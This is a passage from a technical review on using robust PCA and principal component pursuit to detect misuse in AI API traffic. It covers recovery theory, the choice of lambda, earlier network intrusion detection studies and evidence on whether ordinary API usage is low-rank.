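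The default lambda doesn't carry over either. At rank 20, a lambda of 0.045, more than four times the default, satisfies Hsu and colleagues' conditions in the ideal case. In general, the right range depends on properties of L and S that the provider doesn't know. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest running PCP for many values of lambda and looking for a range over which the split stays the same. This takes more computing but no labelled attacks. However, they illustrate it on a clean 25 by 25 matrix, and with noisy traffic the split may change a little with each new value of lambda.

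*The Masked Matrix Separation Problem* (Chen and Wang, 2025) extends the deterministic approach to deviations that have been blurred in a known way. Its example is skin conductance, where each brief nervous reaction produces a slower rise and fall in the signal. If the rows of a traffic matrix are hours, a queue that spreads each burst over the following hours would have a similar effect. The method then recovers the original burst if the blurring is not too severe. For an ordinary table without blurring, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold of 1/6, so it is no easier to meet.

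### Deviations that persist over time

An abuser who finds a profitable use for an account will probably continue it, so deviations in one hour predict deviations in the next. *Recursive Robust PCA or Recursive Sparse Recovery in Large but Structured Noise* (Qiu, Vaswani and colleagues, 2012) analyses a method designed for such cases. For each observation in turn, the method removes everything that lies in its current estimate of the normal subspace, finds the sparsest plausible explanation for what is left, and subtracts that explanation from the observation to estimate the background. From time to time it uses these background estimates to update the subspace.

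Their theorem guarantees that the method finds the exact support at every time step, with high probability, and that the errors in both parts stay small. It requires a good initial estimate of the subspace, a background that is spread out and changes slowly, and advance knowledge of how the background changes. The part of the new background that the method has not yet learned must also be spread out. This last requirement depends on the method's own estimates, so Qiu and colleagues call their result "only a useful step towards" a proof of correctness.

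In their simulations, the requirement held as long as the support changed every few frames. Correlated deviations are therefore acceptable, but permanent ones may not be. An account that misuses the same category at the same rate every hour is the least favourable case. The initial estimate is also a problem for a provider, because it requires a period of traffic that the provider believes to be nearly free of misuse. The provider wouldn't need labelled attacks, but it would still need this prior knowledge, which PCP doesn't require.

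### What recent theory has changed

Much of the newer work makes robust PCA faster or more accurate while keeping the 2009 assumptions. *Beyond Low-rankness* (2025) modifies the nuclear norm to account for smooth variation between neighbouring entries. Its theorem still requires incoherence and a random support, and its bound on the rank has the same form. It also assumes random signs, which does not fit misuse that only raises counts. *RGNMR* (2025), which handles tables with missing entries, also assumes incoherence.

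Gong, Lai and Ma (2026), in *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA*, study a formulation that takes less computation because it writes L as the product of two thin matrices. Under incoherence and a random support, they prove that the true L is a critical point with high probability, meaning that small changes to the factors give no first-order improvement. This doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will reach the true L. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ₀ Alternating Minimization* loosely describes Theorem 1.1's condition on S as bounded sparsity in each row and column, but the theorem requires random positions. Bounded sparsity is closer to what Hsu and colleagues assume.

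*Transformed ℓ₁ Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the biggest departure, dropping both incoherence and any assumption about where the deviations lie. But it requires a known upper limit ζ on the size of every entry in L and S. Such a limit is natural for pixels, which have a fixed range, but less so for request counts. The paper proves only bounds on the error, not exact recovery, even for data without noise.

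For a detector, the bound on S is weak. If S has s non-zero entries and the noise is smaller than ζ, the total squared error in S is at most a constant times s·ζ²·log(n₁ + n₂). A method that always returned an empty S would have a squared error of at most s·ζ². In the running example the logarithm is 9.3, so the theorem's bound is better only if the unspecified constant is below about 0.11. The theorem is more informative about L and about the number of non-zero entries in S, which it can keep within a constant factor of the true number.

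Zhao and colleagues' method did well in simulations. On 300 by 300 matrices of rank 5, with noise and 40% of the entries observed in an uneven pattern, the standard convex method estimated a rank of 23 on average, while the new method estimated 5. The overlap between the estimated and true supports, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.64 to 0.92. But they chose the settings of both methods by comparing the results with the true L, which a provider cannot do.

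### What remains under noise

Theorem 1.1 assumes that L has exactly low rank and that S is exactly zero off its support. Real traffic meets neither condition, but stable PCP allows for noise. Zhou and colleagues limit only the total size of the noise, which doesn't have to be random. Ordinary habits that 20 patterns fail to capture can therefore count as noise, so ordinary traffic need only be close to low-rank.

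With noisy data, the guarantee weakens from exact recovery to the loose error bound given earlier. For a 500 by 500 table with noise of typical size 0.1 in each entry, that bound permits a typical error of nearly 900 per entry, compared with a deviation of 9 in the running example. *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) cites several later papers with better statistical guarantees for noisy data.

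The theorem of Zhou and colleagues also does not guarantee that S can be used as a list of suspects, because it bounds the total squared error without establishing which entries of S are non-zero. An S with small non-zero values for thousands of innocent accounts can satisfy the bound as well as one that singles out the right account. The theorem therefore does not limit the false alarm rate for a provider that flags every non-zero entry, and the provider has to set a threshold by some other means.

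## What network intrusion detection showed

Network researchers had to set alarm thresholds on real traffic several years before PCP existed. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) applied ordinary PCA to two backbone networks, with a threshold taken from a statistical test that needs no labelled attacks, and got very good results. Other researchers then found PCA hard to tune on new data, and some turned to PCP to solve this problem.

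### Ordinary PCA on backbone traffic

The data came from Sprint's European backbone, which carried commercial traffic over 49 links, and from Abilene, an American university network with 41 links. Lakhina and colleagues counted the bytes on each link in ten-minute intervals. A week of counts gives a table with 1,008 rows and a column for each link.

They wanted to find sudden changes in a flow, meaning all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves at another. A flow crosses several links and shares them with many other flows, so even a large spike can be hard to see in the count for a single link.

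Three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance in each table. Traffic on the links follows common daily rhythms, which appear in the first two components of the Sprint data. Lakhina and colleagues checked the components from largest to smallest and stopped at the first with a value during the week more than three standard deviations from its mean. The components before it, four in every dataset, made up the normal subspace.

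### The squared prediction error test

The squared prediction error (SPE) of a ten-minute interval is the squared length of its residual:

SPE = ‖y − PPᵀy‖²

Here y holds the interval's link counts, minus each link's average, and the columns of P are the four normal patterns. The detector raises an alarm when the SPE exceeds a threshold δ², for which Jackson and Mudholkar had derived a formula. It uses only the variances of the discarded components. Let vⱼ be the variance along component j, and let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the sums of vⱼ, vⱼ² and vⱼ³ over those components. With h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²), the threshold is

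δ² = φ₁ · [1 + c√(2φ₂h²)/φ₁ + φ₂h(h − 1)/φ₁²]^(1/h).

The number c sets the false alarm rate. For a rate of 0.1%, c is 3.09, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds once in 1,000 draws. If each of the 45 discarded components of the Sprint data had variance 1, the SPE would average 45 and the threshold would be about 80.

If ordinary traffic has a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a week of 1,008 intervals should produce about one false alarm. Lakhina and colleagues did not check this assumption closely, but they cite evidence that the test tolerates departures from it. The formula does not apply directly to PCP, because it assumes the residuals vary like Gaussian noise, while most entries of S are exactly zero.

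### The same alarms, scored twice

Lakhina and colleagues scored the detector against two lists of anomalies, both made from separate measurements of the flows. For the first list, they subtracted regular cycles, lasting from an hour and a half to a week, from each flow. For the second, they subtracted forecasts made by exponential smoothing, which predicts each value from recent ones. In both cases, they counted the largest remaining spikes as true anomalies.

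| Week | Method of listing anomalies | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, July | Cycles | 9 of 9 | 1 in 999 |
| Sprint, July | Smoothing | 4 of 5 | 6 in 1,003 |
| Sprint, August | Cycles | 7 of 11 | 0 in 997 |
| Sprint, August | Smoothing | 3 of 4 | 4 in 1,004 |
| Abilene | Cycles | 5 of 6 | 10 in 1,002 |
| Abilene | Smoothing | 2 of 3 | 13 in 1,005 |

The best-known result is in the first row, where the detector found every anomaly and raised one false alarm. In the second row, only four of the same ten alarms count as correct. Lakhina and colleagues examined the false alarms and concluded that most were real spikes whose size the two filters had underestimated. They may be right, but they did not try to establish causes, so it is unclear how many of the spikes were attacks.

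The detector raised at least ten false alarms on Abilene, but the formula predicts one. Lakhina and colleagues attribute this to noisier data, which made the filters miss more real spikes.

They also inserted artificial spikes into every flow at every point of a day. The detector found 93% of the large spikes on Sprint and 90% on Abilene. It also flagged 15% of the smaller spikes on Sprint and 5% on Abilene, which they did not want it to flag. A spike of a given size was harder to detect in a large flow than in a small one, because large flows vary more and influence the normal subspace more. An abuser who knows this could hide misuse in a large flow.

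After an alarm, Lakhina and colleagues had to identify the flow responsible. For each flow, they calculated how close the interval would come to the normal subspace if they removed the best-fitting amount of traffic from that flow's links, then chose the flow that brought it closest. When they used the cycles to list the true anomalies, this method identified the correct flow for all nine detected anomalies in the first Sprint week, six of seven in the second, and three of five on Abilene.

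### Why the results were hard to repeat

In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues ran Lakhina's software on a week of newer data from Abilene and Geant, which connects the research networks of 30 European countries. They measured entropy, which is high when traffic spreads evenly over many addresses or ports and low when it concentrates on a few. If a crowd of users suddenly visits one web server, for example, the entropy of the destination addresses falls.

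They inspected a large share of the alarms by hand. They counted an alarm as false if the entropy seemed to fluctuate at random, or if the flow was too small to interest an operator. Their false-positive rate appears to be the share of alarms that were false, so it can't be compared with the 1 in 999 on Sprint. They could not estimate how many anomalies the detector missed.

The share of false alarms depended heavily on the number of components. When Ringberg and colleagues grouped Geant's traffic by the router where it entered, the share ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as they varied the number of components between two and six. When they grouped it by incoming link, increasing the number from six to eight raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%.

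None of the rules tested for choosing the number of components was reliable. The three-standard-deviation rule gave two components for Geant's routers, which led to about three times as many false alarms as the best choice. For Abilene's routers it gave zero, which is impossible. Looking for the point where the variances level off usually came within one or two components of the best number, but even an error that small could noticeably worsen detection.

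A table can have a few dominant patterns and still leave a lot of ordinary variation in the residual. In all the datasets, the first few components stood out clearly from the rest, which suggests low rank. But for traffic grouped by Abilene's incoming links, those components held less than half of the variance, and capturing 90% took at least 95 components.

Grouping traffic by router smoothed the data so much that most anomalies disappeared, while grouping by link produced many small series whose natural variation set off alarms. On Abilene, at least 40% of the link-level alarms were false at every number of components tested. A provider faces a similar choice when it decides how finely to divide its request categories, or whether each row should represent an API key or a whole company.

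Ringberg and colleagues also found a case of an outlier distorting the normal subspace. On November 15, 2005, an outage left 75 of Geant's 77 incoming links without traffic. PCA flagged fewer than 13% of the links because the outage had become part of the learned background. Attackers can also distort the background deliberately.

The last difficulty was tracing alarms to their source. The software attributed each alarm to the series that contributed most to the measurements at that moment, which were not necessarily the ones that had changed. On Geant, it assigned 70% of all alarms to a single router. Ringberg and colleagues point out that such errors probably inflated their count of false alarms, since an inspector who looks at the wrong router will see nothing unusual. They attribute the earlier success to Lakhina and colleagues' familiarity with the method and the data.

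### PCP as a remedy

On paper, PCP addresses several of these problems. In particular, it does not ask for a number of components.

In *Robust Traffic Anomaly Detection with Principal Component Pursuit*, Abdelkefi, Jiang and colleagues (2010) compared PCP with PCA on traffic from the largest router of the Norwegian academic network. They counted flows on the router's nine links in five-minute intervals for a week in April 2010. The data contained real and injected anomalies, which they identified by eye and with existing detectors. At a false alarm rate of 21%, PCP detected all the anomalies, PCA detected 61%, and the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which extends PCA to account for correlations over time, detected 55%.

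Their plots suggest why. When one link came under intense attack, PCA and its extension, but not PCP, also showed deviations on another link at the same moments, although nothing had happened there. In the earlier example, the surge in translation requests created a false shortage of letters through the same effect.

The comparison is encouraging, but a false alarm rate of 21% is very high. If the rate is per five-minute interval, a single router would produce about 60 false alarms a day. The table is also tiny, with 2,016 rows and nine columns. At that size, the recovery theorem of Candès and colleagues limits the rank to 0.16 times ρᵣ/μ, so it would not cover even one pattern unless ρᵣ were above 6. PCP's success here is an experimental result that the theory does not explain.

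Abdelkefi and colleagues say their detector has no parameters to tune, because they took lambda from theory and treated every non-zero entry of S as an alarm. Their printed formula sets lambda to 2 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side. They attribute the formula to Candès and colleagues, whose default is half that value, so the 2 may be a misprint.

A year later, Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis, in *Unveiling Anomalies in Large-scale Networks via Sparsity and Low Rank*, dealt with the problem of tracing an anomaly to its flow when only link counts are available. They minimise

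½‖Y − X − RA‖² + λ∗‖X‖∗ + λ₁‖A‖₁,

where Y holds the link counts, X is the ordinary background on the links, and R is a table of zeros and ones recording which flows cross which links. The sparse table A has a row for each flow and a column for each time interval, so a non-zero entry identifies both the flow and the moment. If every flow had its own link, R would drop out and the problem would be stable PCP in its penalty form. The price is that the analyst has to choose two weights, λ∗ and λ₁.

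In a simulated network with 108 links, 360 flows and 760 intervals, the method found 97% of the anomalies at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, or about 265 correct detections and 27 false alarms. The simulation suited the method, however, because its background was exactly low-rank and its anomalies were randomly placed.

Mardani and colleagues tested the method on three weeks of Abilene traffic from 2008. The flow data had no labels, so they applied their own method to the flows and treated the anomalies it found as the truth. Measured against that reference, the method detected 92% of anomalies from link counts at a false alarm rate of 3%, far better than PCA. This shows that the method can recover from link counts roughly what it would find in the flows, but not that those deviations were real anomalies. The choice of reference also gives the method an advantage over PCA. *Dynamic Anomalography*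 (2012) describes an online version that updates the background as measurements arrive and handles slowly changing routes and missing data.

### Choosing lambda on labelled attacks

Paffenroth and colleagues criticise Abdelkefi and colleagues for using the theoretical lambda without checking how it affects detection. Paffenroth's group ran their own experiment on an intrusion dataset that Lincoln Laboratory produced in 2000 for DARPA, the US military research agency. They used three of the stages of the attack in that dataset. The attacker scans a range of addresses, probes the machines it finds for an administration service called sadmind, and then exploits a vulnerability in that service.

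Paffenroth and colleagues first ran robust PCA on packets recorded before the attack, to learn the ordinary background. For each later packet, they subtracted the nearest mixture of the background patterns and raised an alarm if any of the 94 entries in the residual exceeded a threshold. The method therefore required knowing that the first stretch of traffic contained no attack. It also required labels for the attack packets in the first two stages, which they used to tune lambda and the threshold.

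The number of patterns in the background rose with lambda, from 8 at 0.02 to 24 at 0.05 and 40, the maximum allowed, at 0.15. Ordinary PCA, which corresponds to an infinitely large lambda, gave 49. With so many patterns, PCA treated most of the attack packets in the first two stages as normal, along with many in the third. At the theoretical lambda of 0.01096, the background had too few patterns, so the detector flagged many normal packets.

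A value of 0.157, about 14 times the theoretical one, worked best on the first two stages. It also outperformed the theoretical value at every alarm threshold on the third stage, which was not used for tuning. Paffenroth and colleagues describe the false-positive rate on that stage as close to zero and the detection rate as reasonable.

They calculated the theoretical value from all 8,322 packets, although they had learned the background only from those before the attack. Using fewer packets would give a higher one, but the table has 94 features, so its longer side is at least 94 and it can't exceed 0.103. The value they chose is therefore higher than the theoretical value for any number of packets.

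Two details weaken the success on the third stage as evidence about unseen attacks. Packets that use the sadmind protocol have their own feature, and sadmind is central to both the second and third stages, so the two attacks are different but related.

The best threshold was also close to 1, and all but one of the features are either 0 or 1. If an address or protocol never appears before the attack, no background pattern contains it, so the first packet with it leaves a residual of 1 in that feature. Some of the detections may therefore reflect only a new address or protocol, which a simple list of known values would also catch.

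These results weaken the premise that a provider can tune robust PCA without labelled attacks. Abdelkefi and colleagues used no labels, but they report a false alarm rate of 21%. Paffenroth and colleagues avoided most false alarms with the help of labels. The results support the more modest claim that a few examples of known attacks can be enough to tune a detector for a somewhat different one. A provider could try this, because its classifiers and investigators already supply examples of known misuse, and tuning two settings takes far fewer examples than training a classifier. However, the evidence that such tuning transfers is a single success between stages of the same attack.

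Tuning lambda on ordinary traffic alone would not solve the problem. A provider could raise lambda until accounts it trusts produce few alarms, but without labelled attacks it would not know when to stop. In this experiment, raising lambda far enough would have led back to ordinary PCA, and the labels showed that ordinary PCA missed most of the attack packets in the first two stages.

### From network links to user accounts

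Two studies are closer to API traffic because they use records of what people do with their accounts. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly detection in time series via robust PCA*, wanted to prevent leaks of confidential information from a public-security platform for managing road traffic. They arranged the queries of staff accounts as a matrix and split it into a low-rank and a sparse part. They then listed accounts with significant non-zero entries in the sparse part as suspects.

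Jin and colleagues report that the method was effective on simulated and real data. They use robust PCA in almost the same way as the example with 10,000 accounts. But they assume that users' queries follow regular trends and that malicious queries are sparse and randomly distributed.

Gutflaish, Kontorovich and colleagues were less favourable to robust PCA in *Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2019). They recorded which of 4,702 users accessed which of 11,654 tables in a live database, hour by hour for two months. They compared their own method with several others, including robust PCA, which they applied to a matrix of user-table pairs by hours. The full matrix would have had about 80 billion entries, too many for a server with 40 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory to run all the methods, so they compared them on a random sample of 1,000 users and 1,000 tables. Robust PCA took a little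 under six minutes on this sample, which still had about 1.5 billion entries.

The data contained no known attacks, so Gutflaish and colleagues created anomalies. In one test they swapped two randomly chosen hours, so that a night's activity might appear in the middle of a working day. Neither robust PCA nor ordinary PCA detected the swaps better than guessing. Reordering the hours doesn't change the singular values or the sizes of the entries, so PCP returns the same low-rank and sparse parts in a different order. Each hour therefore gets the same score wherever it is placed.

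Their own method performed best on this test. It learned a single low-rank model of who uses which table, then used the time of day and other features to predict how well each hour should fit that model. It flagged hours that fit much better or worse than predicted. A provider that uses PCP would also have to build time into the columns, for example by counting night-time and daytime requests separately. Otherwise, if a thief uses a stolen account to make ordinary requests at unusual hours, the account will look normal.

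### Old data and small tables

| Study | Data | Basis for calling an anomaly real |
|---|---|---|
| Lakhina and colleagues | Sprint and Abilene, three separate weeks, 1,008 intervals by 41 or 49 links | Two filters applied to the flows |
| Ringberg and colleagues | Abilene and Geant, one week in 2005, up to 2,016 intervals | Manual inspection of alarms |
| Abdelkefi and colleagues | Norwegian academic network, one week in 2010, nine links | Visual inspection, other detectors and injected anomalies |
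| Mardani and colleagues | Abilene, three weeks in 2008 | The same method applied to the flows |
| Paffenroth and colleagues | DARPA dataset from 2000, 8,322 packets by 94 features | Documented attack stages |
| Gutflaish and colleagues | Live database, two months, sample of 1,000 users and 1,000 tables | Injected anomalies |

Except in the database study, all of this traffic is at least 16 years old. The tables are also small. The Sprint table has about 49,000 entries and the DARPA table about 782,000, compared with five million in the 10,000-account example. Three of the studies use Abilene traffic, so they are not fully independent evidence about how traffic behaves. Only one of them uses labels from a documented attack.

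*Efficient Personalized Federated PCA with Manifold Optimization for IoT Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on networks of connected devices, describes an earlier method called robust sparse PCA, which fits a fixed number of patterns (components) and a sparse table of deviations together. The analyst again has to choose the number of components, which caused Ringberg and colleagues so much trouble, as well as a weight on the deviations, which is much like lambda. Szolnoky tested a low-rank split on network traffic in 2026, but to compress the data rather than to find intruders.

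Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a more general explanation for the gap between research results and practice in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Despite many years of research, operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A detector that learns only from normal traffic has to assume that its examples cover everything normal, and network traffic is too varied for that. False alarms are also an unusually serious problem in this field, because an analyst has to investigate every alarm.

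Sommer and Paxson were particularly critical of evaluations. In 2010 they already considered the older DARPA traces from Lincoln Laboratory inadequate for current research. The dataset that Paffenroth and colleagues used comes from the same laboratory and is only slightly newer. Sommer and Paxson did not dismiss anomaly detection, but they advised researchers to start from a specific threat and to understand why a detector flags what it does. That advice is hard to reconcile with trying to catch misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

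## Is ordinary AI API traffic low-rank?

Lakhina and colleagues showed that three or four components captured most of the variation in traffic on a backbone network. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI API traffic or a test of robust PCA on it. The closest studies use similar tools on other data. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) discusses robust PCA as a way for an attacker to estimate the rank of matrices while stealing a model. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) applies ordinary PCA to a model's internal activations on safe prompts, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) learns what benign prompts look like from their embeddings, without a low-rank split.

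The evidence for the first premise is therefore indirect. Engineers have published traces of serving load, companies have published statistics on what customers do, and researchers have measured the geometry of text embeddings. Each kind of evidence applies to a different way of constructing the traffic matrix.

### Volumes over time

Daily cycles are easy to find. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a trace of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts thousands of models in *A Year in LLM Serving*. Throughout the year, traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and dropped overnight and on weekends. *AI Greenferencing* (2025) found a correlation above 0.994 between request counts in consecutive 15-minute intervals in week-long traces from Microsoft Azure.

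Other API traffic is less regular. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 days of traffic from a regional provider of OpenAI's models on Azure. Use of the provider's chat service rose in working hours and fell at night, while its API received irregular, dense bursts of requests that may have come from automated programs.

A table is low-rank when its columns move together, whether or not traffic is regular over time. If every hour has the same mix of input tokens, output tokens and web searches, every row is a multiple of one pattern and the rank is 1, even if the total jumps erratically. The rank rises when columns move separately. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) gives an example from a hosted API, where the number of active users recovered between 9 and 11 p.m. without a proportional rise in requests, so those two columns need more than one pattern.

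Topics differ even more in when they peak. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models, Anthropic (2026) found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, while requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. These figures come from Anthropic's consumer products, but API customers build products for the same people. A table of hours by topics therefore needs several patterns even if every week is identical. In that case it needs at most 168, because a week has 168 hours and the table can't have more than 168 different rows.

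Large clients are a better reason to expect low rank. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service. For one general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The largest clients' request rates rose and fell over 48 hours, but their other characteristics, such as typical request length, stayed mostly stable.

If every client had a completely fixed profile, each hour's totals would be the sum of the clients' profiles, each multiplied by that client's rate in that hour. For this model, 29 patterns would then account for 90% of the requests, even if the table had hundreds of columns, and a surge from a known client would leave no residual. This works for totals but not for averages, such as tokens per request, because averages don't add up across clients. It also depends on how concentrated the traffic is. On a DeepSeek-R1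 workload, the top ten of 25,913 clients sent only half the requests.

Software agents add a flatter daily pattern. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million requests on a large agent platform. Automated triggers started 35.8% of tasks, and these were spread more evenly over the day than tasks started by people. A low-rank model can easily represent a flat pattern, but the flatness also makes activity at 3 a.m. less informative.

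Low rank is plausible for volumes over time, but it means little when the table has few columns. A table of a dozen metered quantities has a rank of at most 12. A provider has to break the figures down by model, region or topic to get hundreds of columns, and more of the columns will then vary independently.

### Accounts by categories

API use is concentrated in a few kinds of work. In the September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic matched a sample of API traffic to standard descriptions of work tasks. The least common 80% of task categories made up only 10.5% of use. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 32% of API traffic in November 2025, up from 28% in August, and fixing software errors alone accounted for a tenth.

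These figures are column totals, which barely constrain the rank of the traffic matrix. For example, if ten accounts send ten requests each, the totals might be 60 debugging requests, 30 translations and 10 legal questions. The rank is 1 if each account sends six, three and one of these, but 3 if six accounts only debug, three only translate and one only asks legal questions. With 10,000 accounts and 500 categories, the same column totals could come from a matrix of rank 1 or of rank 500.

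The rank depends on how accounts combine categories, and there is little public evidence about that. The best available data are on which models accounts use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that accounts on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, put about 79% of their tokens on a single model. Nixon and colleagues also found that most users concentrated on a few models. If every account used exactly one model, a table of accounts by models would need a separate pattern for each model in use.

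Of the 9,174 models in the trace from Nixon and colleagues, 5,252 were private ones that individual users had deployed for restricted access. A customer who is the only user of a model has a usage pattern that no other customer shares, which violates the incoherence condition. Tasks probably overlap across customers more than models do, since a firm can use one model for twenty tasks. Still, this is a reason to avoid columns that only one customer uses.

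Scaling matters as much as specialisation. The running example standardises each category, so all 500 columns have the same variance. If its categories followed the distribution Anthropic found, the 400 least common ones would account for about a tenth of the requests but four fifths of the variance. Without standardisation, a few patterns may fit the table well regardless of how the least common categories vary.

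Large accounts have a similar effect. If 29 accounts send 90% of the requests, 29 patterns reproduce most of the raw table, even if the other accounts share nothing with them or each other. A few patterns could therefore explain 95% of the variance in a provider's raw counts simply because some customers are large and some categories are popular.

### Many simple customers can make a complicated table

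If a group of customers all use the API in the same proportions but in different amounts, each account is a multiple of one profile, so the group lies on a line through the origin. Several such groups lie on several lines, which form a union of subspaces. PCA and PCP fit one subspace that contains all the lines instead of representing each line separately, and that subspace can have as many dimensions as there are lines.

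Suppose the 10,000 accounts fall into 200 types of 50 accounts each. Each type uses one category that no other type uses, and each account's volume is independent of the others. The other 300 categories are empty. Each row has only one non-zero entry, so none of the 200 columns in use is a combination of the others, and the rank is 200 out of a possible 500. A type and a volume describe each account completely, so 20,000 numbers are enough for all the accounts, while the low-rank description takes 2.1 million.

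Here PCP puts every type in S and leaves L empty, which is worse than producing a long list of patterns. If all accounts of a type have volume v, keeping that type in L adds √50 × v, or about 7.1v, to the objective, while moving it to S adds only 0.01 × 50 × v, or 0.5v, at the default lambda. The kind of certificate described earlier proves that an empty L is optimal for any positive volumes. A detector that flagged every non-zero entry of S would therefore flag all 10,000 accounts.

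Splitting the table by type doesn't solve this, because the pattern is still too concentrated in one category. With 50 accounts and 500 categories, the default lambda is about 0.045, so moving the type to S adds only 2.2v to the objective, compared with 7.1v for keeping it in L. PCP would treat that category as background only if lambda exceeded about 0.14.

Real customers' usage overlaps more. A software firm and a bank both debug code, and most firms write emails. If each customer type's profile covers many categories, PCP is more likely to keep it in L. But 200 independent profiles still give a rank of 200, far higher than the recovery theorem can be expected to cover.

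Even a correct background of rank 200 would be a poor detector, because it contains every mixture of the 200 types, including mixtures that no customer uses. An account that has only translated documents could start sending the kinds of requests a security-testing firm sends without leaving a residual. A model that kept the types separate could flag the change.

The stable clients that Xiang and colleagues observed fit the picture of separate lines, since their profiles differ from one another and mostly only their rates change. However, those profiles describe request lengths and timing, not topics. It is still unknown whether a provider's customers resemble 20 shared patterns or 200 separate types, and the answer probably differs between providers.

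### Embeddings

Text embeddings often have far fewer important directions than coordinates, so a table of requests by embedding dimensions looks like the most promising of the three designs. But different ways of counting those directions can give very different results.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying within the data. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated a similar number for variations of a text that language models had written. It embedded the variations in 768 dimensions and counted the directions needed to reproduce the differences accurately. The count was between 4 and 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and between 10 and 21 for Mistral-7B.

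Those numbers describe the neighbourhood of one text. API traffic covers thousands of topics, and each neighbourhood can extend in its own directions. Similarly, a long thread wound around a room has intrinsic dimension 1, but no plane contains it. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that local dimension varies even among single-token embeddings, and is lower where the neighbours are closely related in meaning. API traffic is therefore another union of subspaces, with topics in place of customer types.

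Some common estimators of intrinsic dimension measure very local structure, which makes them a poor guide to global structure. TwoNN, which *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) uses to compare embeddings across tasks, uses only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) found that, of the several estimators it compared, TwoNN correlated most weakly with the share of variance in the leading principal components. PCP needs one flat subspace for the whole table, so a low TwoNN value is not evidence that PCP will work.

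Effective rank describes the whole table. If σₖ is the k-th singular value and pₖ is its share of the sum of all singular values, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

When r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. The participation ratio, which *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) uses, works with the variances vₖ along the principal components instead:

participation ratio = (Σ vₖ)² / Σ vₖ².

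Both measures allow for directions with unequal variance, but they weigh them differently. For example, if embeddings have 768 dimensions, and one direction holds 60% of the variance while the other 767 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 2.8 and the effective rank is about 690. Capturing 95% of the variance takes 673 directions, although the participation ratio alone would suggest that three are nearly enough.

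Embeddings are called anisotropic when their variance is spread unevenly across directions. The example is invented, but strong anisotropy is common, and the dominant directions may have little to do with content. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) counted how many components held 80% of the variance in embeddings of invoice text. DeBERTa needed few, but its first component had a correlation of over 90% with the length of the embedding vector. SBERT, which is trained to capture meaning, needed more, so the more informative embeddings were less low-rank.

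*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found related evidence across nineteen embedding models. The more variance a single coordinate held, the more there was to gain from replacing cosine similarity, the usual way to compare embeddings. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86. A dominant coordinate can apparently make it harder to compare what texts mean.

A steep drop after the first few singular values is therefore weak evidence that ordinary traffic is low-rank. L may capture vector length or some other quirk of the embedding model but leave out ordinary differences in subject. Scaling every embedding to length 1 and subtracting the average would reduce the effect of these quirks. It may also show that the rest of the table is not very low-rank.

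### What is ordinary keeps changing

A background learned from last year's traffic would be badly out of date. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming rose from about 11% of tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than 50% by late 2025. The average prompt had grown about fourfold, to over 6,000 tokens. *AGFT* (2025) reports that context-heavy requests on Azure rose from 45.8% of the workload in 2023 to 91.6% in 2024.

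Agents have pushed this further. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined four days of agent traffic on one deployment, where the median request had between 50,000 and 100,000 input tokens but only 200 to 500 output tokens. The medians on the platform Zheng and colleagues studied were 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens. In 2024, an account sending requests like these would have stood out on many platforms.

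However, growth doesn't necessarily raise the rank. If more programming accounts join with the same profile, L gains rows but no new pattern. The rank rises when customers combine categories in new ways, which a product change can cause. In the March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) explained that Claude Code, its coding agent, splits work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. A customer who switches to Claude Code can therefore get a new profile while doing the same job.

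PCP can absorb a change of this kind if it affects enough accounts. Suppose a new use adds the same amount to each of k accounts in each of c categories, and those entries are otherwise zero and separate from the rest of the table. Each unit of that amount adds √(kc) to the objective if this block of entries goes in L and 0.01 × kc if it goes in S, so PCP puts the block in S until it covers 10,000 entries. A workflow that spans 20 categories would need 500 accounts to reach that size, and until then every early adopter looks like a deviation. Such workflows do appear quickly. Anthropic reported that two of them, sales outreach and automated trading, at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026.

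Individual users change too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including more sensitive ones such as mental health. A detector that compares each account with its own past would flag customers simply for becoming comfortable with the product.

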